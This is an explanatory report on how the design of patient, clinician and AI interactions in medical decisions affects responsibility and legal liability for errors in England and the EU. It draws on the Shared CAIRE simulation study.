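# Patients, Clinicians and AI in Medical Decisions: How the Design of the Interaction Affects Responsibility for Errors

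## How patients, clinicians and AI can share a medical decision

AI decision support is software that supplies information, predictions or recommendations for a decision about a patient's care. For decades only clinicians used it. *How generative AI reconfigure clinician–AI and clinician–patient relationships* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI in this arrangement as invisible to the patient. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, learn from text and can hold a conversation, so a patient can now question an AI directly, at home or during an appointment. Designers can therefore choose who talks to whom. The choice matters most when a decision harms the patient, because someone then has to explain the decision and may have to pay compensation. Researchers disagree about whether including the patient in the exchange divides responsibility more fairly or only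 adds a participant while the clinician still takes the blame.

### What the software does

The simplest systems draw attention to a finding, such as a suspicious area on a chest X-ray, and the radiologist still reads the whole image and writes the report as usual. Other systems make predictions. For example, a family doctor enters a patient's details into a calculator and gets an estimate of the risk of a heart attack. Some systems go further and recommend a course of action. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, give the example of a diabetes tool that reads a patient's electronic data and advises starting insulin. Conversational systems answer patients in ordinary language, as when someone asks a chatbot what their new blood test results mean before seeing the doctor.

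*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of how clinicians work with AI tools. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, and only 26 concerned choosing or planning treatment. About 86% reported favourable results, though researchers chose their own measure of success for each study and few tracked patient outcomes. Researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it, so there is much better evidence on whether AI helps doctors find more hip fractures than on who is responsible when a doctor and an AI both miss one.

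### What the patient knows

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, defines shared decision-making as a process in which a person and a healthcare professional work together to reach a joint decision about care, based on the evidence and the person's preferences, beliefs and values. They start by agreeing what to talk about. The professional goes through the risks and benefits of each option, always including no treatment, and may ask the patient to explain the information back to check that they have understood it. The two then settle on a plan and a date to review it. The notes should record the decision and what the patient said was important.

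Shared decision-making suits decisions that have more than one medically reasonable answer. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a physician who is drawn to the treatment that promises the longest life, when the patient would accept a shorter life of better quality. Scans and blood tests cannot settle that choice. The same review notes that clinicians often skip shared decision-making because they lack time or training. In the United Kingdom, however, doctors must seek to explore the needs, values and priorities that influence a patient's choice, under *Decision making and consent*, guidance from their regulator, the General Medical Council.

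Patients also know simple facts that their records lack. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient who injects insulin at home and whose eyesight is failing. Suppose the diabetes tool finds that this patient's blood sugar is rising despite the insulin. A prefilled syringe would help, while a higher dose, which is the obvious response to the blood sugar alone, could do harm.

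Weiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering 452 visits at two medical centres in Chicago. Patients answered a questionnaire beforehand about difficulties with their care, and software searched their records for warning signs such as missed appointments. In 29.9% of visits only the questionnaire revealed a warning sign, and in 11.3% only the record did. The software looked for a short list of signs, so the first figure probably overstates what a careful reader of the whole record would have missed. When clinicians received this information, their care plans accounted for 57.7% of the relevant circumstances, compared with 50.1% in the control group. Six months later, the patients' problems had improved no more often than in the control group. Across both groups, though, the odds of improvement were about twice as high when the plan took the patient's circumstances into account, which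 suggests that giving clinicians this information helps only if they act on it.

Medical records can also contain mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three American health systems and found that 21.1% of the 22,889 who had read their doctors' notes believed they had found a mistake. About two in five of those people thought it was serious. One patient reported being advised to end a pregnancy because a sac measured 25 mm with no sign of an embryo, but the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. The rate is rough because it relies on patients' perceptions and only about a fifth of the people invited answered the survey. AI software that took its data from the note in the pregnancy case would start from 25 mm, and a patient who never saw its output would have no chance to object to it.

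### Four questions about any arrangement

Four questions are enough to describe most ways of combining a patient, a clinician and an AI system:

- Who sees the AI's output?
- Who can question it, by asking for reasons or supplying a missing fact?
- When does the clinician enter?
- Who makes the final decision?

In a one-way design, which Lawton and colleagues call the standard model, the AI takes in electronic data and sends the clinician a recommendation. Neither the clinician nor the patient can converse with the AI. The clinician either accepts the recommendation or makes a different decision. The clinician may talk with the patient at length, but nothing the patient says goes back into the AI's calculation.

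In a dialogue design, the patient and clinician discuss the AI's output, or the patient exchanges information with the AI. Lawton and colleagues sketch one version of each. In the first, the diabetes tool shows the likely blood test results, or the risk of a heart attack, under each treatment without recommending one, and the patient and clinician talk these over. In the second, the AI asks the patient about any worries over insulin and takes part in a three-way conversation before anyone decides.

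In another arrangement, sign-off, a clinician approves the result afterwards. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes six designs, including some in which the AI talks with the patient outside the consulting room and the clinician later approves or vetoes the result. These arrangements differ on the four questions as follows.

| Arrangement | Who sees the output | Who can question it | When the clinician enters | Who makes the final decision |
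|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation sent to the clinician | Clinician | Nobody; the clinician can only accept or replace it | When the recommendation arrives | Clinician |
| Predictions that patient and clinician discuss | Both | Both, with each other; the software does not reply | Before the discussion | Clinician, after the discussion |
| Three-way conversation | Both | Both, and the AI replies | During the conversation | Clinician, after the conversation |
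| AI talks with the patient, clinician signs off | Patient during the conversation, clinician later | Patient during the conversation; the clinician can veto | After the AI has prepared a decision | Clinician, by approval or veto |

The last column hardly changes. "A human makes the final decision" is true of a doctor who has spent twenty minutes with the patient and the predictions, and also of one who approves a finished decision between two other tasks. Readers can't tell from the phrase what the human knew or whether they had a real chance to notice an error.

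It is also not always clear which human is meant. NHS England's *guidance for patients and service users* says that professionals give advice and the patient makes the final decision. Its *guidance for health and care professionals* says that staff should reach that decision in consultation with the patient, using their professional judgement. Its *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals*, written for the information governance staff who look after patient data, says that health professionals make the decision, "taking into account outputs from AI solutions". NHS England last edited both sets of staff guidance in May 2026, so the discrepancy is not left over from an earlier draft. The three would be consistent if the clinician decides which treatments to offer and the patient decides whether to accept one, but none of them specifies when the clinician must become involved. The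 data protection guidance does require human review of automated decisions to be "substantial and not just a token gesture", but it doesn't define how much review is enough.

Some arrangements fit neither design neatly. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, clinicians use a tool named AI Consult, mainly for difficult or unclear cases. According to the *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the clinician decides whether to open it, picks a prompt, reads the recommendations and follows or bypasses them. The clinician has more control over the exchange than in the standard model, but the patient has no part in it. At the other extreme, Shen and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the patient deals mainly with the AI and clinicians step in only in particular situations. Nobody has yet defined who must oversee or correct the AI's reasoning in this arrangement.

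### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on medical AI often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, which hides most of what is in dispute. Responsibility covers a party's duties and its part in causing an outcome. Accountability is the obligation to explain and answer for how one carried out those duties. Liability means the legal consequences of harm, usually an obligation to pay compensation.

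Suppose a developer releases a faulty update, and the diabetes tool begins to recommend too much insulin for people with weak kidneys. A hospital doctor follows the recommendation and a patient collapses. The developer bears much of the responsibility because it introduced the error, but the doctor had a duty to check the dose. The doctor must also explain to the patient what happened. If a court in England finds the doctor negligent, the hospital pays as the doctor's employer, so the developer may neither pay for the error nor explain it to the patient.

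Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, point out that a clinician or hospital can use a tool unreasonably even if the tool meets every European rule on its design. They propose dividing accountability according to who controlled a risk and could have prevented it. Developers would answer for design and validation, hospitals for training and monitoring, and clinicians for judgement about the individual patient. European law does not currently divide accountability this way.

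### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

All of the arrangements in the table depend on the clinician to catch the AI's errors, and people are not very good at this. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Madeira and colleagues report that people rely too heavily on automated output when the system looks technically advanced, when their institution endorses it or when they are short of time. All of these conditions can easily occur together in a hospital. They concede that direct evidence from psychiatry, their own field, is limited.

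Adding an explanation to the AI's output often helps, but not always. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that looked at explanations or at displays of the AI's confidence. In 38 of them, these features made the output easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, because some kinds of explanation added to the user's mental load or made the AI seem more certain than it was.

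A clinician can also follow an AI without trusting it. Madeira and colleagues describe clinicians who feel equally exposed whether they depart from an approved tool without recording why or follow it and the patient is harmed. Algorithmic deference means following the output against one's own judgement, for instance to avoid blame. It needs a different remedy from automation bias, because better knowledge of the tool's weaknesses will not help a doctor who already suspects that the tool is wrong. The two look the same in the records, which show that the AI proposed something and the clinician agreed.

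Blame then tends to fall on the clinician. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the general pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example from industry is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as it should but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.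 Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage overlooked the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The argument rests on a few famous accidents and the reporting around them, so it shows that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does. An obstetric clinician interviewed after a simulated consultation for the 2025 white paper by Lawton and colleagues expected to be blamed if an AI's output led to the wrong advice about a birth. Because the warning signs were in the patient's notes, the clinician reasoned, a panel of experts would conclude that the output had misled the doctor, and "it would be my fault". The 2024 paper by Lawton and colleagues uses a narrower term, "liability sink", for a person who absorbs legal liability for a system's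 errors while having little control over the system.

In a one-way design, the clinician is clearly the human closest to the machine. A dialogue design changes the clinician's position, though not necessarily for the better. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to be more comfortable accepting liability when they understand the decision and have a real say in it. Shen and colleagues see a risk that clinicians will have to verify whatever the AI tells patients, which would add to their work and liability. Patients may be exposed to blame too. Elish argues that users of automated systems, as well as professional operators, can be blamed for a system's errors, and a patient who forgot to mention a symptom to a chatbot would be easy to blame.

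## When an AI recommendation to a doctor is wrong: liability in England and the European Union

A man with type 2 diabetes attends an NHS hospital clinic. An AI tool reads the coded entries in his record, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and blood results, and recommends that he start insulin. The doctor accepts the recommendation. Three weeks later the man's blood sugar drops so low that he faints on the stairs and breaks his hip. This example expands on one in a 2024 paper by Lawton and colleagues and leaves open what went wrong.

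The man's chances in an English court depend heavily on why the recommendation was wrong. He may work nights and often skip meals, which makes insulin more dangerous for him, and nobody coded this in his record, though the doctor could have found out by asking. Or the developer may have trained the tool on too few patients of his ethnic background, so that it overstates their need for insulin, a flaw nobody in the consulting room could see.

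### The claim against the doctor

To win a negligence claim, the man must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the injury. A doctor owes a duty to a patient in clinic, so the dispute starts with the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law requires. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis, so support from other doctors is not always a sufficient defence.

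NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, acknowledges that case law has not yet clarified how this applies to care involving AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of senior judges and lawyers, published the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which is the nearest thing to an authority but does not bind the courts. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's interpretation of the statement for clinical negligence, concludes that the Bolam test still applies.

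Experts would therefore tell the court what a reasonable diabetes doctor would have done with this tool and this patient. They would be very unlikely to defend a doctor who started insulin without asking how the man eats, whatever the software recommended. If the fault lay in the training data, the doctor would have a much better defence, because the hospital supplied the tool, its advice looked plausible, and most colleagues would have followed it. Clyde & Co expects defendants in such cases to argue that it was reasonable to rely on the tool, so there was no breach of duty and the claim fails.

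However, a professional who does not understand a tool well enough may, for that reason, have failed to take reasonable care, so a doctor who pleads ignorance in court may be admitting the breach. Refusing to use AI also carries some risk. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who could face criticism for ignoring, without a logical reason, a system that is good at finding tumours.

A careless doctor is not liable if the carelessness made no difference to the outcome. The man must show, on the balance of probabilities, what would have happened with proper care. If a careful doctor would have learned about the skipped meals and still prescribed the same insulin, the man's claim fails. It may also be hard to establish what the AI would have recommended if the doctor had used it properly. But Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that if a professional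 should have recorded a decision about the reliability of an output and didn't, the court may view the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

### The claims against the hospital

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the court found the doctor negligent, the hospital trust would have to compensate the man. A trust cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because an AI is not a legal person, so a claim on this basis would fail if the doctor acted reasonably.

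The trust also owes the man duties of its own. He could argue that it chose an unsuitable tool or failed to train its staff. He could also rely on its non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. Mandagere relates the taskforce's example, in which an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care that it took on. The same reasoning should cover advice on treatment. The man would presumably still need to show that somebody, though not necessarily the doctor, was careless, for instance that the developer never checked the tool's accuracy across ethnic groups.

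NHS Resolution confirms that its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care involving AI, even when staff used a tool in ways that their employer had not approved. The doctor in the example will almost certainly pay nothing, but may still face a finding of fault after a long wait, and perhaps an investigation by the General Medical Council.

### The claims against the developer

The man may be able to claim against the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but only if the tool counts as a product. The Act imposes strict liability, so he would have to prove a defect and the injury it caused, but not that anyone was careless. It dates from a time when products were physical goods. Clyde & Co suggests that a radiology machine with built-in AI might qualify, while a chatbot may not. A diabetes tool that runs on the hospital's ordinary computers has the same problem as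 the chatbot.

If a court did accept the tool as a product, it would assess whether the tool was defective when it was supplied, so an error introduced by an update a year later would not count. The developer could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawton and colleagues add that these claims are expensive to prepare even when the product is not opaque software.

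The man could sue the developer in negligence instead. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. The flaw in the insulin tool seems to meet these conditions, because a developer can count how many patients of each background are in its training data and a doctor can't. But the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. The man would also need the developer's internal records and an expert who could interpret them.

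If the patient sues only the doctor and the trust and wins, they can seek a contribution from the developer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows someone liable for damage to recover a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. The doctor and the trust must therefore show that the developer is liable to the patient, which means they face the same obstacles that deterred the patient from suing it.

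The contract between a trust and a developer can make it easier or harder for the trust to recover money from the developer. NHS Resolution tells trusts to require manufacturers to hold indemnity cover and to establish a clear route for recovering money. Lawton and colleagues warn that a developer may have used its contract to exclude contribution claims. Doctors rarely negotiate these contracts, though the terms affect them. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

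### The doctor as a liability sink

The doctor is therefore the easiest to sue. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence than one against the developer and involves a shorter chain of causation, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. NHS Resolution also considers it "far more likely" that patients will pursue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer.

Lawton and colleagues add that, in the one-way design, the doctor did not choose the training data and cannot inspect the AI's reasoning. Forming an opinion before consulting the AI helps only when the two agree. If they disagree, the doctor must decide whether to trust a recommendation that nobody can explain. NHS guidance nonetheless warns that the clinician may have to answer in law for the decision, hence the term "liability sink".

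The paper compares doctors to drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. The driver had no time to react but would probably be liable in a country with fault-based rules, such as the UK. Doctors usually have more than a second, so the comparison exaggerates their difficulty. The paper is more convincing about what happens after an error. Clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and many cope by learning from the mistake, but if nobody can explain why the AI recommended insulin, the only lesson may be to stop using the AI.

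The argument is convincing about whom patients will sue but weaker about who will lose. A doctor who reasonably followed a tool with a hidden flaw should have a defence under Bolam, and the man with the broken hip may then get nothing unless he succeeds against the trust or the developer. In that case the law has failed the patient more than the doctor, although defending a claim is an ordeal even for a doctor who wins. The liability sink remains a prediction until courts have decided some cases.

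Doctors' organisations take the prediction seriously. The Medical Protection Society indemnifies doctors, and its foundation paid for the 2025 white paper by Lawton and colleagues. In its 2026 report *Closing the AI liability gap*, the Society warns that clinicians risk bearing all the legal responsibility when a defective system harms a patient, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The law firm JMW, in *AI in the NHS*, calls these fears "misplaced", because clinicians must verify a tool's advice in any case and the law has coped with new techniques before. This is a good answer if the problem was the skipped meals, but not if it was the training data, because the doctor could not have worked out through professional judgement which patients the developer had left out.

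### Whether conversation makes the liability fairer

Lawton and colleagues propose dialogue designs as part of the remedy because the doctor would weigh several kinds of information and opinion, much as in a meeting of specialists from different fields. They think this familiar role gives the doctor enough "genuine understanding and agency" to make the liability fairer, but they concede that the doctor may still be liable.

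In the example, the tool would now predict the man's blood sugar with insulin, with different tablets and with no change, and he and the doctor would discuss the figures. He would quite likely mention his night shifts, and the conversation could prevent the injury. If he mentioned them and the doctor took no notice, few people would object to holding the doctor liable.

The conversation would not correct the flaw in the training data. The tool would still overstate how badly the man would do without insulin, so even a thoughtful discussion between him and the doctor would rely on the wrong numbers. An AI that could explain itself might not help. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) points out that an explanation of a system whose workings nobody can follow is only an approximation, and may mislead. Dialogue therefore helps most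 with mistakes for which it was already fair to blame the doctor, and least with hidden defects, which are the main reason for thinking the doctor's liability unfair.

It would also strengthen the doctor's legal position in some ways and weaken it in others. A doctor who understands the predictions is less exposed to the charge of using a tool they did not understand, and a good note of the conversation is evidence of careful reasoning. But a doctor who received only predictions can't say that they followed a recommendation, and the choice of insulin was entirely theirs.

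The patient also bears some risk, because a court in England can reduce compensation if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the harm. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports the taskforce's view that this partial defence should remain available when AI causes harm, although courts are less likely to find non-commercial users negligent. If the man had told a conversational AI that he ate regular meals, the defendants would raise this.

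The 2024 paper relies on a reformed product liability law to cover defective AI information. In the later white paper, Lawton and colleagues want that reform to come before hospitals deploy tools that recommend treatment. Until the law is reformed, they recommend that hospitals deploy only tools that give clinicians information. They would then have developers and others share liability with the clinician, an arrangement they call "Clinician responsibility plus". The interim rule would stop the tool from recommending insulin but not from displaying a wrong prediction, so it would reduce the pressure on the doctor to follow the tool without closing the gap in the law.

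### The same injury in the European Union

If the clinic were instead in Lisbon and the developer first put the tool on the market in January 2027, EU Directive 2024/2853 would apply. This directive replaces the 1985 directive on which the English Act is based. According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to implement it. Older products stay under the old rules, so for years a patient's rights may depend on when a developer released its software.

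Software is a product under the directive, with or without hardware. The man must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but he gets help that he would not get in England:

- **Disclosure.** Once he has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within reason. He might ask for the make-up of the training data and the tool's accuracy for different ethnic groups.
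- **Presumption of defect.** The court can presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence. As Madeira and colleagues explain, it can also do so in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
- **Presumption of causation.** If he establishes a defect, and it is of a kind likely to have caused his injury, the court can presume that it did.

The developer can rebut each presumption and can also dispute that the tool was defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a prediction tool to be right every time. If the tool wrongly recommends insulin to 3 patients in 100 and the man is one of the three, he may have no claim. His case is much stronger if the tool makes this error for 15 in 100 people of his background and the developer gave no warning.

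Under the directive, he may be able to sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, the importer of a foreign product and, in some circumstances, other businesses in the supply chain. If more than one is liable, he can recover the whole sum from any of them. The directive does not cover the doctor, but the man can still sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence under national law.

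Article 13 bears directly on the liability sink, because it says that a developer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective tool recommended insulin and the doctor carelessly agreed, the developer would still owe the man full compensation. It could then try to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital, if national law allowed that.

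The court can reduce the patient's compensation, or refuse it altogether, because of his own fault. He has little opportunity to be at fault before he starts the insulin in the one-way design, but in a conversation he answers questions, and a developer could point to a wrong answer as evidence of fault.

None of this helps much if the tool was sound and the clinic used it badly. Suppose the developer's instructions told clinicians to ask about meals, and the hospital never passed them on. The man would then need a claim based on fault. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims, which would have provided for disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption that a breach of duty had influenced the AI's output and led to the damage. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it foresaw no agreement. As Madeira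 and colleagues observe, patients therefore depend on each country's negligence law and rules of evidence. The patient in Lisbon is much better placed than the one in England if the training data were at fault, but not necessarily if the problem was the skipped meals.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm and does not provide compensation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which generally include AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

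The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, the developer of a diabetes tool that counts as a medical device does not yet have to meet the oversight requirements.

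When the duties take effect, they could work against doctors. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys a fast and accurate system and asks its doctors only to check the results. Because checking takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon approve whatever the system recommends. The clinic can point to a human overseer, but that person's main function is to take the blame when something goes wrong, even though the clinic designed the workflow. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a doctor in this position.

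The duties could also help move liability towards the developer. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient might therefore argue that the developer made proper oversight impossible, for example by giving the doctor no way to see that the tool had very little data on people like the patient. No one yet knows how courts will treat that argument.

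### Reform in England

The directive does not apply in England, where reform is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, opened a consultation that runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals in its *Product liability* would bring English law closer to the EU's.

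| | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | EU Directive 2024/2853 | Law Commission's provisional proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software without hardware | Probably not a product | A product | A product, including AI systems |
| Proof of defect | The patient must prove it | The court can presume it in defined circumstances | A rebuttable presumption and a risk-sharing mechanism where evidence is exceptionally difficult |
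| Changes after supply | Defect assessed at the time of supply | Developer answers for updates within its control | Clearer rules on liability after substantial modification |
| Final time limit | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear | 25 years for latent harm |

The Law Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. A developer could presumably still argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw when it supplied the tool. That defence should not succeed if the developer could have found the flaw by counting the patients in its own data, but it may matter for more unusual failures.

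Other official bodies have been more cautious. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Medical Protection welcomed the National Commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations on product liability law. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. An English patient injured by the insulin tool before the law changes will have to sue under the present law, most likely starting with the doctor and the hospital.

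## The Shared CAIRE study: six ways to use AI in a consultation

In 2024 Lawton and colleagues predicted that doctors would accept liability more readily if they could discuss an AI's output with the patient instead of merely approving it. The same team then ran Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project of the University of York and Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust. NHS doctors held simulated consultations with actors, with whom they could discuss the output of a pretend AI shown on a screen. In some designs the AI talked to the patient first, but the doctors generally preferred one in which the patient never talks to the AI.

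The results are in the 2025 white paper by Lawton and colleagues, though several of its figures are inconsistent with one another. *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes* (Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton, 2024), an earlier conference paper, covers only how the team designed the software with clinicians and patient representatives. The university also announced academic papers on the interviews and the legal implications, but the white paper still appears to be the only full account of the results.

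### Six designs for the same consultation

One of the study's cases is a lorry driver with diabetes who may need to start insulin. Suppose that he is worried about keeping his licence and that nothing in his record mentions this. Lawton and colleagues compared six designs, which they call models:

1. No AI. The doctor reads the record, asks the driver what he thinks, and they reach a decision together. This ordinary consultation served as the comparison.
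2. Recommendation only. The AI reads the electronic data and advises insulin without giving its reasons. The doctor talks to the driver, then accepts the advice or makes a different decision. This is the standard model.
3. Information only. The AI picks out facts and figures that bear on the decision, such as the risks of starting insulin, but recommends nothing. The doctor and the driver talk as usual.
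4. Recommendation with information. The doctor gets the figures as well as the advice, and then has the same conversation with the driver.
5. Sign-off. The AI talks to the driver and agrees a decision with him. The doctor either approves it or rejects it and arranges an ordinary consultation.
6. AI interview, then consultation. The AI talks to the driver and passes the conversation to the doctor, along with a recommendation and supporting information. The doctor then sees the driver before anyone decides.

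In the first four designs, the driver's worry affects the decision only if he tells the doctor. With sign-off, he can tell the AI, but the doctor has to notice it in the transcript. The AI interview gives him two chances to mention it, though he may have to repeat everything. None of the six is the three-way conversation that Lawton and colleagues imagined in 2024, because the AI has always finished talking before the doctor arrives.

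### How the simulations worked

The prototype looked like an ordinary hospital record system with an extra button that opened what was presented as AI output. The researchers had written every output in advance, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. According to the University of York's *Doctor Says No*, the doctors learned only afterwards that no AI was involved.

Twenty-one doctors took part, ranging from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each had three consultations over about two hours, with a different design each time. Diabetes doctors had to decide whether a patient should start insulin, and obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean. Actors played the patients, using prompts based on the concerns of a five-member patient panel.

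The researchers decided in advance when the AI would be wrong. For the lorry driver and a pregnant social media influencer, clinical guidance gave a clear next step and the AI recommended it. The guidance was just as clear for two other patients, but the AI's recommendations contradicted it. One of them had a vertical scar and had previously given birth at 26 weeks. The AI recommended a vaginal birth, although an obstetric participant called this history a well-established reason to avoid one. The last two cases, a diabetic patient with an irregular heartbeat and a woman whose previous birth had been traumatic, had more than one reasonable answer, and the AI presented only one.

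The team interviewed the doctors after each consultation and again at the end, and the actors filled in a short survey. To imitate the Bolam test, outside clinicians then read transcripts and judged the decisions.

Because the outputs were fixed, everyone who met the woman with the scar under a given design saw the same bad advice. Researchers could hardly arrange that with real software or real patients. But the study was small for the number of things it varied. Six designs and six cases make 36 combinations, so with only 63 consultations, each combination came up fewer than twice on average. If a doctor disliked a consultation, it is hard to know whether that was because of the design or the case.

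### What the doctors wanted from the AI

The doctors liked having numbers. One diabetes doctor, who knew the risks of treatment but not the exact figures, could show the figures to the patient on the screen. An obstetric doctor expected to save time in clinic by not having to check guidelines. Others asked where the numbers came from and wanted references beside them.

They were much less happy with recommendations, particularly bare ones. An obstetric doctor complained that the AI had ignored a patient's mental health and her traumatic last delivery, which were central to the decision about the next one. A colleague found the advice "impersonal". *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a separate study based on interviews with 20 health professionals, reports a similar view from a family doctor, who thought the software could flag a patient red, amber or green but should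 not make the decision.

Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians "generally preferred" the information-only design, but don't report how many. Each doctor tried only three of the six designs. If the researchers had allocated them at random, about four of the 21 doctors would have tried both the information-only design and the AI interview. The preference is plausible because the doctors explained it consistently, but few of them can have compared those two designs directly.

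Members of the public may trust a medical decision less when the AI suggests a diagnosis than when it only highlights features in the images. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations. Some read about an AI that only highlighted features, and others about one that also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the decision was 5.37 with the highlights alone and 5.00 with the suggested diagnosis. People were about equally willing to follow the doctor's advice, however, so the lower trust may not change what patients do.

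In a second experiment, with 570 people, the same difference appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor examined the images first and then consulted the AI. Shared CAIRE did not compare timings, so it doesn't show whether doctors would mind recommendations less if they had already formed their own opinion.

The AI's conversations with patients were unpopular. One doctor described "nit picking" through the transcript for information, and another found it too wordy. That seems fixable, since this kind of software can also summarise conversations. A diabetes doctor raised a more awkward problem. Patients need to feel heard, so the doctor would have to discuss the same things with them again, and might even have to pretend not to have read the transcript.

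After her AI interview, the pregnant patient with abnormal blood sugar saw the same doctor. The AI had recommended insulin based on a test that the doctor considered wrong. The doctor felt that the decision had "already been made" and that the consultation would consist of backing out of it. Because the patient had taken part in the exchange with the AI, the error reached her before anyone with medical training had seen it.

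Sign-off fell furthest short of its aim, which is to save a consultation whenever the doctor agrees with what the AI and the patient have decided. Every doctor who tried it (probably ten, judging by the totals) asked to see the patient. One explained that the decision needed more information. Another said that reviewing the lorry driver's case this way had made them more confident in their own recommendation, so the transcript was of some use even though it didn't replace the appointment.

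These doctors could easily call the patient in, because they had no waiting list and no manager counting appointments. In the overloaded clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues imagined, the same doctors might well sign. The result is good evidence that doctors are uneasy about approving a decision they took no part in, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse to do so when busy.

### Who would take the blame

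Every doctor expected to be liable if a patient came to harm. "You can't blame a tool for the decision you make," one said. Another compared the AI's advice to NICE guidelines, which doctors may depart from but remain responsible for applying. One doctor thought doctors would not be liable if the AI read the notes, talked to the patient and made the decision without any input from a doctor, but none of the six designs allowed that.

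This unanimity contrasts with an Alan Turing Institute survey, cited by Lawton and colleagues, in which only 30% of doctors clearly understood who was responsible for an error involving AI. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor can be unsure of the law and still expect to be blamed. Lawton and colleagues think the participants' expectation is correct, although patients who sue will not always win.

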